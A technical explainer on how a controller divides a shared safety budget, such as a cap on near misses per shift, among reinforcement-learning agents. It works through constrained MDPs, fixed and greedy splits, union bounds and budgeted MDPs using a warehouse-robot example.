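# Dividing a shared safety budget among learned agents under one controller

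## What does it mean to divide a safety budget?

A safety budget is a cap on the total harm or risk that a group of machines may cause. The problem of dividing it arises when one program, the controller, assigns work to several subordinates that have each learned their own way of doing it. The controller may be a planner, a learned policy or ordinary software, and the subordinates may be robots, software agents or the separate skills of a single robot. Someone outside the system sets the cap for the whole group, and a subordinate that observes only its own behaviour cannot determine whether the group is under it. The controller therefore has to turn the cap into something each subordinate can act on.

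Suppose a warehouse planner sends jobs to two robots, A and B. Each robot follows a policy, a rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. The policies come from reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, in this case the number of pallets delivered. A second number, the cost, goes up by one at every near miss, say whenever a moving robot passes within half a metre of a person. The operator accepts at most ten near misses per shift from both robots together. This limit is the safety budget, and the planner divides it by assigning each robot a share. The shares matter because avoiding near misses slows a robot down. A robot that is allowed none waits at every corner, but each near miss the planner allows A leaves one fewer for B.

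Most of the theory for this situation was developed for limits on things other than harm. *Constrained Multiagent Markov Decision Processes* (de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues, 2021) surveys planning methods for agents that are independent except for something they share, such as warehouse robots sharing floor space, electric cars sharing a power line and advertising campaigns sharing an account. The survey also separates limits that deplete from limits that renew themselves. A safety budget depletes, so after seven of ten allowed near misses, three remain for the rest of the shift. A rule that only one robot may use aisle 4 at a time sets a limit that renews itself, because using the aisle now doesn't make it less available an hour later.

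### A limit on cost, kept apart from reward

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A run consists of steps. At step $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$, the policy $\pi$ picks an action $a_t$, and the next state follows with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. Each step yields a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and, separately, a cost $c(s_t,a_t)$. The task is to find the policy that solves

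$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le B,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all the runs that the policy might produce, $H$ is the last step and $B$ is the limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the same definition with discount factors, which make later steps weigh less. A near miss at the end of the shift is as bad as one at the start, so the version here leaves them out. In the warehouse, the state describes both robots, the action is a pair of movements, and $c$ counts the near misses of that step.

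A simpler method drops the constraint and subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward, such as five pallets per near miss. This sets how many pallets each near miss counts for, but it doesn't limit the number of near misses. On a busy day, when a risky shortcut saves more time, the same weight leads to more of them. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this makes fixed penalties a poor default for non-negotiable requirements. In one of their examples, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be removed, and finding a penalty weight that achieved this took seven full training runs. Sometimes no weight works. Their smallest example asks for the $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ that minimises $\cos x$ while $\sin x$ stays below some level $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The answer is $x=\arcsin\epsilon$, but minimising $\cos x + w\sin x$ gives $\pi/2$ for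 every weight $w$ below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0 for every weight above 1, which uses none of the allowance. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, construct a reinforcement-learning problem with the same defect, in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the best policy that respects the thresholds. Ramirez and colleagues also argue that limits make changes easier to hold people accountable for, which may matter more in practice. Raising a limit from ten to fifteen is a visible decision, while lowering a weight from five to four looks like routine tuning. They accept penalties for quantities that are only preferences. Weights that adjust during training until the limit holds work differently and are discussed below as prices on cost.

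### Three kinds of limit

"At most ten near misses per shift" can mean at least three things. $C$ is the total cost of one run, which here is one shift.

The CMDP constraint $\mathbb{E}[C]\le B$ limits only the average cost over many shifts. Suppose the limit is ten near misses per shift, and the robots cause none on half of all shifts and twenty on the other half. The average is ten, so the policy meets the limit exactly, even though half the shifts have twice as many near misses as the operator allowed. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the standard constraint gives no guarantee for individual runs, and that experimenters can only estimate the average from finitely many runs. Its safety theorem guarantees, with probability at least $1-2\delta$ over the randomness of learning, that every policy chosen during training has an acceptable average cost. That figure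 is not the probability that tomorrow's shift stays under ten near misses.

Other papers are less careful with the wording. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) describes its limit as the maximum allowable sum of costs over an episode, but its formal constraint is on the expected sum. A limit on the sum in every episode would be a much stronger guarantee.

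That stronger guarantee is the per-run limit, $\mathbb{P}(C\le B)=1$, under which no shift has an eleventh near miss. Wachi and colleagues show that the total stays within the limit exactly when the cost of each step is no larger than the remaining budget, so a designer can add the remaining budget to the state and let the policy become more cautious as it shrinks. This works only if a safe action always exists. Once the count reaches ten, the robots need something to do that cannot cause another near miss, such as standing still, but even that may not be safe for a robot halfway across a busy aisle. Wachi and colleagues also point out that the stricter limit usually lowers the reward. Planning is harder too. For independent agents with known models, de Nijs and colleagues report that a linear program finds the best plan under an expected-cost limit in polynomial time, while the integer programs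 for strict limits can take time exponential in the number of agents.

A chance constraint, $\mathbb{P}(\text{bad event})\le\delta$, allows a bad event with probability at most $\delta$. In the form that Wachi and colleagues describe, the bad event is entering an unsafe state at any step of the run, so an operator might require that a robot enter a closed-off maintenance bay on at most one shift in a hundred. The event can also be "more than ten near misses", which gives a per-run limit that may occasionally be exceeded. The constraint doesn't measure severity, so a shift with eleven near misses counts the same as one with sixty. Where severity matters, Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2022) suggest bounding the average of the worst outcomes. Their paper, *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, is motivated by the case of buildings on one power network.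 They also observe that the mean of a distribution generally gives no information about its tails.

If a cost cannot be negative, its mean places a weak limit on how often large totals occur. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a total of $a$ or more is at most the mean divided by $a$. A mean of ten therefore allows twenty or more near misses on at most half of the shifts, and the two-sided policy above reaches that limit. To lower the limit to one shift in twenty using this inequality, the operator would have to cut the mean to one near miss. De Nijs, Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *Bounding the Probability of Resource Constraint Violations in Multi-Agent MDPs*, obtain a better bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to sums of independent quantities. According to the later survey, even that bound was loose in experiments, and the remedy gives up the strict guarantee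 because it relies on estimated violation rates.

An expected-cost limit converts more cleanly to a chance constraint when the cost counts steps spent in unsafe states. The probability of ever entering such a state is at most the expected number of steps spent in one, so limiting that number to $\delta$ also limits the probability to $\delta$. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a cost function on this principle and notes that meeting the chance constraint does not imply meeting the expected-cost limit. A robot that enters the closed bay on one shift in a hundred and then spends fifty steps there meets a chance constraint of 0.01, but its expected count is 0.5 steps per shift, fifty times the corresponding expected-cost limit.

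The choice of limit depends on whether a good run can make up for a bad one. Boutilier and Lu, in *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2016), defend the expected-cost limit for advertising because the policy runs many times and budget can be moved between runs. That seems right for money, since an advertiser can offset Monday's overspending by underspending on Tuesday. The argument is much less convincing for injuries, and de Nijs and colleagues recommend strict limits wherever an overrun does significant harm. Many of the best-known learning algorithms nevertheless use expected cost. Wachi and colleagues say this approach is popular because it gives cost the same mathematical form as reward, and they add that such algorithms usually try to meet the limit only by the end of training.

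### The division problem

Suppose the planner looks at one robot alone and asks how much it could deliver if its own near misses had to average at most $b$ per shift. That is a small CMDP with limit $b$. Solving it for every $b$ gives the robot's value curve, $V_i(b)$, the best reward that subordinate $i$ can earn with share $b$. With $n$ subordinates, the division problem is

$$\max_{b_1,\dots,b_n\ge 0}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}V_i(b_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{n}b_i\le B.$$

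Dividing the budget replaces one large problem about all the subordinates' movements with a small problem for each subordinate and a choice of $n$ numbers. This greatly reduces the computation, because each added subordinate multiplies the number of joint states but adds only one small problem.

*Solving Very Large Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Meuleau, Hauskrecht and colleagues, 1998) applies this structure to planning air campaigns, where the subordinate processes are targets and the budget is a stock of weapons. Boutilier and Lu used it to divide an advertiser's money among many internet users. In both settings, the decision-maker knows how much of the budget an action will use before taking it, since launching three weapons uses three weapons. A robot that takes the short way around a corner does not know whether a person is standing on the other side, so it cannot know in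 advance how much of its safety budget the move will use. A share of a safety budget therefore limits something the subordinate influences but does not fully choose, which is one reason to be wary of applying results about money to harm.

The formula rests on assumptions, and a warehouse can break each of them.

- **Costs add up.** The total must be the sum of what the subordinates cause. Two near misses that pin the same worker against a shelf may be worse than two separate ones, and a single incident that both robots log will count double.
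- **Each cost has one identifiable author.** Boutilier and Lu never state this as an assumption. It sits in their notation, where each cost depends on one user's state and the action applied to that user. If A and B approach a person from opposite sides, and either robot alone would have left room to step away, the near miss has no single author and no obvious share to come out of.
- **Subordinates do not affect each other.** Meuleau and colleagues require that resources given to one task have no bearing on the state of any other. If A blocks an aisle and B detours through the packing area, B meets more people than it otherwise would. B's value curve then depends on what A does, and nobody can draw it for B alone.

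Rewards must also add up, or the sum of the curves is the wrong quantity to maximise. When all these assumptions hold, researchers call the subordinates weakly coupled, meaning that they affect each other only through the budget. In their survey, de Nijs and colleagues describe this influence as anonymous, because an agent is affected by how much of the budget the others leave but not by which of them used the rest. When the assumptions fail, the subordinates can commit a joint breach, in which they together exceed the limit even though each keeps to its share.

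The two robots work at the same time, but in many systems the subordinates take turns. A single robot might have one skill for driving to the shelf, another for lifting the pallet and a third for crossing the packing area. In the hierarchical method of Gorbov and colleagues, a high-level policy sets a new subgoal every $k$ steps and a low-level policy steers towards it, while one limit covers the summed cost of all these stretches. Taking turns lets the controller see how much of the budget the first skill used before it decides how much the second may use. But it also breaks the third assumption from the outset, because the second skill starts wherever the first one stopped. If the first saved budget by leaving the robot in a crowded corner, the second has to use more. Meuleau and colleagues similarly distinguish subprocesses that run concurrently from problems divided into regions of the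 state space, and their method covers only the concurrent kind.

### Two robots and ten near misses

A small numerical case makes the methods easier to compare. The limit is $B=10$, the two robots have the value curves

$$V_A(b)=12\sqrt{b},\qquad V_B(b)=6\sqrt{b},$$

and $b$ is the average number of near misses per shift, so a share of 2.5 makes sense. The curves are illustrative. Nobody measured them, and their simplicity is the reason for choosing them. They have robot A delivering twice as much as robot B from any given share, perhaps because A works the longer aisles, where a shortcut saves more time. They also say that a robot with no budget delivers nothing, which is too harsh, since a very careful robot would still deliver something. Adding a fixed number of pallets to either curve would raise the total and leave the best split where it was.

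Both curves flatten as the budget grows. Robot A gains 12 pallets from its first unit of budget, about 5 more from its second, and about 2 from its tenth. A robot with a small budget uses it on the risks that save the most time, so by the tenth unit, the remaining risks save little time for the budget they use. Robot B's curve flattens in the same way at half the height, so a unit of budget can be worth more to B than to A if A already has a large budget. We return later to how a controller that knows both curves should weigh this.

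The flattening shape can be proved, at least for expected-cost limits. Suppose a robot tosses a coin before each shift and follows a policy that averages four near misses on heads and one that averages none on tails. Its overall average is two near misses, and its average reward is halfway between the rewards of the two policies. The value at a share of two is therefore at least that midpoint. The same argument works for any two shares and any bias of the coin, so the curve cannot bend upwards. Boutilier and Lu prove that value curves never fall and never bend upwards when policies may randomise, and that over a finite number of steps the curves consist of straight pieces. The square roots used here smooth over those pieces. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) establishes the same shape for constrained reinforcement learning more generally.

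Under a per-run limit the coin does not help, because a shift that comes up heads may have four near misses when the share allows two. Without randomisation, the curves that Boutilier and Lu compute rise in steps, because extra budget adds no reward until there is enough to make a new course of action possible. Either way, a learned robot may fall short of its curve, since $V_i(b)$ is the best reward attainable with a share $b$ and training does not always find the best policy.

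## What does a fixed split guarantee, and what does it waste?

A fixed split sets each agent's share before the run and doesn't change it during the run. The warehouse planner assigns each robot a number of allowed near misses at the start of the shift, and after that neither robot needs to communicate with the planner or the other robot. If both stay within their shares, the total cannot exceed the limit. But a fixed split loses reward because the planner has to divide the budget before it is clear which robot will need it.

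### Equal and proportional shares

The simplest rule gives each of $n$ subordinates $B/n$, so A and B may each cause five near misses. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes the same rule for aircraft. System failures caused about four accidents per ten million flight hours, and the target for all systems together became less than one. A large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each condition may cause at most one accident per billion hours.

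The figure of 100 matters because an aircraft with 200 such conditions, each just meeting its share, would have twice the accident rate that the target permits. An equal split needs a reliable count of the subordinates, and a controller that can start new worker agents mid-run doesn't have one unless it reserves some shares for them. Under a per-run limit, rounding also wastes a little of the budget. If three robots share a limit of ten near misses, each gets 3⅓ but can use only three, so one is left unallocated.

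Proportional rules give each subordinate a weight $w_i$ and set

$$b_i = B\,\frac{w_i}{w_1+\dots+w_n}.$$

The weight can represent size. PTC's *Allocation Methods*, a help page for reliability-engineering software, lists equal splits among subsystems and among components. Splitting equally among components gives a subsystem with more components a larger total share. In the warehouse, the equivalent of component count would be hours driven or jobs assigned.

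The weight can also come from past need. ReliaSoft's *ARINC Allocation Model* describes a rule that takes its weights from the subsystems' present failure rates and assumes the subsystems are in series, so any one failure makes the whole system fail. Suppose that before the limit existed, A averaged nine near misses per shift and B averaged six. Scaling both down by a third gives shares of six and four.

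This rule is easy to calculate and to defend in a meeting, but it bases each robot's share on how much budget the robot used in the past, not on what it gained by using it. A badly trained robot that clips corners for no benefit has a high count, so the rule gives it a large share. If the planner recalculates the shares every month, a robot that becomes more careful also loses budget to one that doesn't.

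### Why strict shares protect the total

Let $C_i$ be the cost that subordinate $i$ causes in one run. If costs add up and every subordinate keeps to its share on every run, then on every run

$$C = C_1+\dots+C_n \;\le\; b_1+\dots+b_n \;\le\; B.$$

The first inequality holds because each subordinate keeps to its share, and the second because the planner hands out no more than it has. The argument doesn't involve probabilities, so it holds whether or not the robots' near misses are independent. The robots also don't need to exchange messages, because Robot A can stay within its share of five near misses without knowing how many B has caused or whether B is switched on.

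The guarantee holds even if the robots get in each other's way, as long as each can keep to its share whatever the other does. If A blocks an aisle and B has to detour through the packing area, B may deliver fewer pallets, but it will still have at most five near misses. A near miss that neither robot logs is a more serious problem, because it isn't counted in the total.

If the shares limit expected costs instead, taking averages on both sides shows that the average total is at most $B$. The total in a single shift can still go far above the limit, as a later section explains.

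### Splitting a small probability

Chance constraints are harder to divide. De Nijs and colleagues point out in their survey that they are not additive, so a limit on the probability of failure ties the agents' planning problems together. The union bound gets around this by replacing the probability with something that does add up. Let $F_i$ be the event that subordinate $i$ fails during a run, let $\delta_i$ be the probability of failure that its share allows, and let $N$ be the number of subordinates that fail. Then

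$$\mathbb{P}(\text{any failure}) = \mathbb{P}(N\ge 1) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[N] = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{P}(F_i) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i \;\le\; \delta.$$

The first inequality holds because a run with three failures counts once on the left and three times on the right. As with per-run shares, the result holds however the failures are related.

With ten subordinates and an overall limit of 1%, an equal split allows each a 0.1% chance of failure. The true overall risk depends on how often failures coincide. The last column shows what would happen if the controller raised every share to 1%.

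| How the ten failures are related | Overall risk at 0.1% each | Overall risk at 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| Never two in the same run | 1% | 10% |
| Independent | 0.9955% | 9.56% |
| Always all together | 0.1% | 1% |

Independence makes almost no difference at this scale. If the failures were known to be independent, the controller could raise each share from 0.1% to about 0.1005%, a gain that hardly justifies the work of proving independence. The bound wastes a lot only when failures coincide. If all ten agents always fail together, nine tenths of the allowance goes unused.

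Learned subordinates could plausibly fail together, since ten robots running copies of one policy may all misread the same reflection on a wet floor. But if a controller raises each share to 1% on that assumption and failures rarely coincide, the overall risk is close to ten times the limit. Without strong evidence about how failures are related, it seems reasonable to leave some of the allowance unused.

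By the union bound, a fixed split still gives a guarantee when each robot stays within its share on most shifts but not all. If A and B each stay within five near misses on 99% of shifts, their total stays within ten on at least 98%. The true figure is probably higher, because the total can stay within ten even when one robot exceeds its share, as when A has six near misses and B has two.

A controller that is willing to assume independence can hold back a reserve from the total instead. The reserve comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the total is likely to stray above its mean. In a doctoral thesis on agents that share resources such as electricity, de Nijs (2019), in *Resource-constrained Multi-agent Markov Decision Processes*, derives its size. To keep the probability of an overrun below $\alpha$, the average total has to stay below

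$$B-\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1/\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{n}m_i^2},$$

where $m_i$ is the most that subordinate $i$ could possibly use. Suppose a robot can cause at most ten near misses in a shift, and the operator accepts an overrun on 5% of shifts. For two robots and a limit of ten, the reserve is 17.3, more than the whole budget. For a hundred robots and a limit of 500, it is 122, which leaves an average of 378 to divide. The reserve grows with the square root of the number of robots while the limit grows in proportion to it, so the method only becomes useful for large groups. De Nijs reached a similar conclusion from experiments with simulated rovers and heaters: for small groups, there was no benefit in permitting occasional overruns unless the designer accepted a very high risk of them.

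### Idle budget and misplaced budget

A fixed split wastes budget when a subordinate turns out not to need its share. In one of the thesis's examples, a heater has permission to draw power at a certain hour, but the house may already be warm enough by then, so the heater stays off and the power goes unused. In the warehouse, if A breaks down before the shift begins, B is still allowed only five near misses. On its value curve, B delivers 13.4 pallets with five and could have delivered 19.0 with all ten.

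If the agents leave five near misses of the safety budget unused, the people on the floor are safer, and the only loss is the extra pallets the agents could have moved. An operator who cares much more about near misses than about throughput may not mind that loss.

De Nijs constructed a toy problem to show how large the loss of reward can become. Each of $n$ agents enters a lottery and wins with probability $1/n$, independently of the others. A winner needs one unit of a resource to collect a prize worth 1, and only one unit exists. A strict fixed split has to give the unit to a particular agent before the draw, so it earns $1/n$ on average. A controller that waits for the draw can give the unit to any winner, and it earns

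$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)^n,$$

which is the probability that there is at least one. With ten agents, that is 0.65 against 0.10. As the number of agents grows, the fixed split's value falls towards zero and the other approaches $1-1/e$, or about 0.63.

An expected-cost limit raises the average reward to 1, but it does so by letting demand exceed the budget in some runs. Each agent needs the unit with probability $1/n$, so the average demand is exactly one, and the limit lets every agent use it. With ten agents, two or more need the unit in about 26% of runs, and all of them try to use it. If the unit were an allowance for one dangerous manoeuvre, the extra reward would come from runs in which the robots performed more than one.

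Budget can also go to the wrong subordinate when nothing sits idle. With five near misses each, the two robots deliver

$$12\sqrt5+6\sqrt5\approx 40.25$$

pallets. Moving one near miss from B to A costs B 1.42 pallets and gains A 2.56, so the total rises to 41.39. This is the six-to-four split that past need suggested earlier, but it was an improvement only because A happened to have the higher count. If B had averaged nine near misses and A six, the same rule would have given B the larger share, and the total would have been 38.70, worse than the equal split. The next section shows how a controller can find the best split from the value curves.

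### Allocation in advance in the survey

De Nijs and colleagues call any method that fixes shares before the run preallocation, and they divide these methods by what a share has to cover. A deterministic preallocation covers the most that an agent could use in any run, so it can guarantee a per-run limit, or "hard limit" in the survey's terms. A stochastic preallocation covers only the agent's average use, so it suits expected-cost limits, or "soft limits". Neither class needs communication during the run.

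Most of these methods compute the shares and the policies together from complete models of the agents, rather than using a simple rule such as equal shares. For a soft limit, a linear program can do this. Its variables are the probabilities that each agent is in a given state at a given step and takes a given action. Multiplying each probability by the budget that action uses and adding up the results gives the average total use, and one more constraint keeps this below the limit. Column generation instead plans for each agent separately, with a penalty for using the budget, and then chooses the best mixture of the resulting policies. It finds an equally good solution, and the agents' plans can be computed in parallel.

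For a hard limit, the planner adds an on-off variable for each agent, resource and step. Switching it on reserves a whole unit, and the agent's policy may use the resource only if the variable is on. A policy with a 1% chance of needing the unit therefore reserves as much as one that is certain to need it. This makes the guarantee strict but can leave much of the budget idle. The variables can also make computing time grow exponentially. According to the survey, a planner can use them only for the limits that must be hard and enforce the rest only on average.

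Strict preallocation wastes more of a safety budget than of an electricity budget, because a robot cannot know in advance how much of its share a move will use. De Nijs and colleagues observe that when usage depends on a state the agent cannot fully see, a hard guarantee requires certainty that the agent is not in a state where it would use too much. In the warehouse, the planner would have to count every blind corner taken at speed as a near miss. A budget of five near misses would then allow only five fast corners, even if people stood behind only one.

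According to the survey, preallocation loses reward because the planner assigns resources when uncertainty is greatest. The size of the loss varies widely in practice. The lottery is close to a worst case, because only a winner can use the resource and nobody can predict who will win. In a simulated heating problem, de Nijs compared an optimal strict preallocation with two methods that settled conflicts over power at every step. Solution quality did not differ significantly between the preallocation and the better of the two methods. The comparison covers only problems small enough for the preallocation program to solve within half an hour. The result makes sense for heating, because a house loses warmth slowly and a heater that gets no power at one step can usually wait for the next.

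### When a fixed split is the sensible choice

A fixed split is a good choice when a hard limit has to hold and agents cannot communicate reliably during the run, because strict preallocation is the only class in the survey's scheme that can guarantee the limit in that case. It also suits small groups with predictable needs, such as a few robots that work similar routes every day. In such groups, little of the budget sits idle, and a reserve based on averages would consume most of the limit.

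Roughly equal shares can also be preferable even when they earn less. De Nijs notes that maximising the total reward may give everything to one agent, which may be unacceptable when agents act for different people. With a safety budget, it also matters who is exposed to the harm. Giving A most of the near misses puts most of the risk on whoever works in A's aisles, which is a drawback in addition to losing the pallets B could have delivered.

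A system that normally moves budget between agents can keep a fixed split as a back-up for when communication fails, as de Nijs suggests. If the budget depletes, the back-up has to divide what is left, not the original total. Suppose robot A has caused six near misses and robot B one when the connection drops. If both went back to the morning's shares of five, A would already be over its share and B could cause four more, bringing the total to eleven, one over the budget. The planner can avoid this by attaching a split of the remaining budget, here three near misses, to every message and requiring each robot to stay within its part until the next message arrives.

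## How would a controller that knows its subordinates choose the split?

A controller that knows every value curve can find the best split by comparing what a little more budget would be worth to each subordinate. Suppose the warehouse planner has some split in mind and moves a small amount $\epsilon$ of budget from robot B to robot A. A's deliveries rise by about $\epsilon V_A'(b_A)$, where $V_A'$ is the slope of A's value curve, and B's fall by about $\epsilon V_B'(b_B)$. If A's slope is steeper, the move raises the total. If B's is steeper, the opposite move does. A split can therefore be the best one only if the last unit of budget is worth the same to every subordinate:

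$$V_1'(b_1)=V_2'(b_2)=\dots=V_n'(b_n)=\lambda.$$

The exception is a subordinate with a share of zero, whose slope may be lower than $\lambda$ because the controller has nothing to take away from it. Since the curves flatten, the condition is also sufficient. Any move away from such a split takes budget from one subordinate at a loss of at least $\lambda$ per unit and gives it to another at a gain of at most $\lambda$ per unit.

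In the running example, the slopes are $6/\sqrt{b_A}$ and $3/\sqrt{b_B}$. They are equal when $b_A=4b_B$, so with ten near misses to divide, A gets 8 and B gets 2. The robots then deliver

$$12\sqrt8+6\sqrt2\approx 42.43$$

pallets, against 40.25 for equal shares, and both slopes are 2.12 pallets per near miss. A's curve is only twice as high as B's, but A gets four times the budget. In general, curves of the form $k_i\sqrt b$ lead to shares proportional to $k_i^2$.

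Instead of taking the gain of about two pallets, the operator can lower the limit from ten near misses per shift to nine. The best split is then 7.2 and 1.8, which delivers 40.25 pallets, exactly as many as an equal split of ten.

The planner can reach the same split by handing out near misses one at a time, each to the robot that gains more from it. A gets the first (a gain of 12 pallets) and B the second (6). A gets the next five, for gains that fall from 4.97 to 2.56, then B gets one for 2.49 and A gets the last two for 2.36 and 2.19. A ends up with eight and B with two. This greedy method works because each robot's gains shrink as its share grows. If B gained nothing from its first three near misses and 30 pallets from its fourth, the planner would never give B its first.

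### A value curve for every state

The planner still needs a way to compute the curves. Solving an ordinary CMDP gives only one point on a curve, because the limit is fixed. Boutilier and Lu introduced the budgeted Markov decision process (BMDP), which treats the available budget as part of the state. Solving it gives a function $V(s,b)$, the best expected reward from state $s$ with budget $b$. Each state therefore has its own value curve, so a robot that starts its shift in a crowded corner has a different curve from one that starts in an empty aisle. The model assumes that every state has at least one action that uses none of the budget, so a feasible policy exists even when the budget is zero.

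A dynamic programme computes these curves backwards from the last step. Without the discounting that Boutilier and Lu include, the value with $t$ steps left is

$$V^t(s,b)=\max_{a,\;b'}\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{t-1}(s',b'_{s'})\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,b'_{s'}\le b,$$

where $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that $s'$ comes next. The maximisation picks an action and also a budget $b'_{s'}$ for each state that might follow. These later budgets can differ from one another, and some can be larger than $b$. Only their average, plus the immediate cost, has to fit.

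Suppose a robot at a junction has two moves left. The short route leads to an aisle that is busy half the time and quiet the other half. In a busy aisle, the robot can wait and deliver nothing, or push through and deliver 4 pallets with an average of one near miss. In a quiet aisle, it can drive slowly and deliver 3 pallets with no near misses, or drive fast and deliver 5 with an average of one. A unit of budget therefore adds 4 pallets in the busy aisle but only 2 in the quiet one, so the busy aisle should get it first.

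With no budget, the short route delivers 1.5 pallets on average. Allowing one near miss in the busy aisle raises the average to 3.5 pallets and uses 0.5 units of budget on average, because the aisle is busy half the time. Using another 0.5 units to allow fast driving in the quiet aisle raises the average to 4.5 pallets. The curve for the short route therefore has corners at budgets of 0, 0.5 and 1. In general, the programme sorts the straight segments of all the next states' curves by slope, scales each by the probability of its state and joins them end to end. Boutilier and Lu prove that this greedy procedure gives the best value for the chosen action.

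Suppose the robot can also take a long route that delivers 2 pallets and never causes a near miss. At a budget of zero, this route delivers more than the short one. The robot's best curve is now the upper edge of all the corner points taken together, which runs from 2 pallets at a budget of zero to 3.5 at 0.5 and 4.5 at 1. With a budget of 0.25, the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between the long route and the short route with a budget of 0.5, and delivers 2.75 pallets on average.

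This construction produces the curve described earlier, which is concave (it never bends upwards) and made of straight pieces. It is concave because the segments are joined in order of falling slope, and the coin toss keeps it concave. With a finite number of actions, next states and steps, the curve has a finite number of corners. Over an infinite horizon, it is still concave but may have infinitely many corners. Some models don't need the coin toss. *Welfare Maximization Algorithm for Solving Budget-Constrained Multi-Component POMDPs* (2023) proves concavity in whole-number budgets for one kind of component.

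The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of steps, which is the main computational problem. Boutilier and Lu deal with it by merging neighbouring segments that have nearly the same slope.

The junction also shows what it means to respect a budget in expectation. A robot with a share of 0.5 has to act as if its budget were 1 when it finds the aisle busy and 0 when it finds the aisle quiet. The plan therefore has the robot use twice its share on half of its trips.

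### Dividing the budget as a knapsack problem

Once the controller has a curve for each subordinate's current state, it faces a version of the multiple-choice knapsack problem. In that problem, items are grouped into classes, and the packer must take exactly one item from each class without exceeding a weight limit. Here each subordinate is a class, and the corner points of its curve are the items. An item's weight is its budget, and its profit is the value at that budget.

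Choosing only whole corner points is an integer program. Boutilier and Lu also let a subordinate mix two neighbouring corners by the coin toss described earlier, and then a greedy algorithm finds the optimal allocation. The controller computes the slope of every segment, or "bang for the buck", and adds segments from the steepest down until the budget runs out. If the remaining budget covers only part of the last segment, one subordinate randomises. This is the equal-slope rule for curves with corners, since no segment left out is steeper than any segment added. For 1,000 users, the allocation took 1.47 milliseconds on average.

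The result is the best fixed split, but it may not be the best joint policy. Each user's policy ignores what happens to the other users, so it can't spend more on its own user when another loses interest. Boutilier and Lu expect this loss to be small when there are many users. They also test repeated allocation, which a later section covers.

### The advertising experiments

Boutilier and Lu tested the method on advertising, so the budget in their experiments is money, and their policies keep spending within it only in expectation. Their first model is synthetic, with 15 states that describe a customer's interest in a product and five levels of advertising intensity, over 50 steps. The exact curves had 3,066 segments per state on average and took 1,055 seconds to compute. Merging similar segments for the first 45 steps and computing the last five exactly took 29 seconds, and no value was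 off by more than 0.21, or 0.36% at that point. Merging throughout took 18 seconds, but the largest error was about 18%.

They then compared the greedy split with an equal split for 1,000 customers spread evenly over 12 of the states. Values are net of the money spent.

| Total budget | Greedy split | Equal split | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39,819 | 36,997 | 7.6% |
| 2,000 | 44,560 | 40,312 | 10.5% |
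| 5,000 | 53,178 | 47,142 | 12.8% |
| 10,000 | 58,357 | 53,774 | 8.5% |

The gain comes entirely from customers being in different states, so the two splits are identical when all customers start in the same state. Boutilier and Lu found a smaller gain, at most 6.5%, in a model with 451,582 states that they built from a large advertiser's records.

In another experiment, more relevant to a safety budget, Boutilier and Lu held each customer to the money left in that customer's own share, instead of letting the policy spend more in some states and less in others. With all 1,000 customers starting in the same state, the value fell from 18,110 to 6,329 under a total budget of 10,000, and from 8,210 to 4,106 under a budget of 1,000. The same effect occurs on a smaller scale at the junction. A robot that enters either aisle with exactly 0.5 left delivers 3 pallets on average instead of 3.5, because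 half of its budget goes to the aisle where the budget is worth less.

These figures may overstate the loss from strict shares, because the restricted policy still took its actions from curves computed for average budgets. A dynamic programme that plans for strict budgets from the start might do considerably better. In the model built from real records, the restriction made almost no difference, apparently because advertisements had little influence on those customers.

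The unrestricted policy often overspent. In one run with a budget of 10 per customer, average spending was 10.012, but the standard deviation was 15.24, and about a third of the customers went over 10. Across 30 simulated runs, the total exceeded the global budget in 13, by 11.7% in the worst case. These runs had a thousand independent customers, whose variations partly cancel out. Based on the reported standard deviation, the total should typically differ from its mean by about 5% of the budget. For two robots with the same relative variation, the figure would be 108%, so a limit on expected cost would barely constrain spending in any particular shift.

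### Two earlier ways of using the models

The greedy step predates the BMDP. Meuleau and colleagues used it in an air-campaign planner, where the budget is a whole number of weapons and no run can use more than the stock. The planner computes each target's value curve in advance, then assigns weapons one by one to the target with the highest marginal value. The curves are concave for a reason specific to this problem. If each weapon misses with probability $q$, at least one of $m$ weapons hits with probability $1-q^m$, so each additional weapon adds less than the one before.

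Standard dynamic programming on the joint problem took about ten minutes for 5 targets and 50 weapons and up to six hours for 6 targets and 60 weapons. The decomposed method handled thousands of targets and tens of thousands of weapons in under 15 minutes. Meuleau and colleagues report that both the decomposed method and much cruder rules came close to the optimum on small problems, and they concede that those problems were too easy to reveal differences between the methods. On larger problems the decomposed method clearly beat the cruder rules, though nobody could compute the optimum for comparison.

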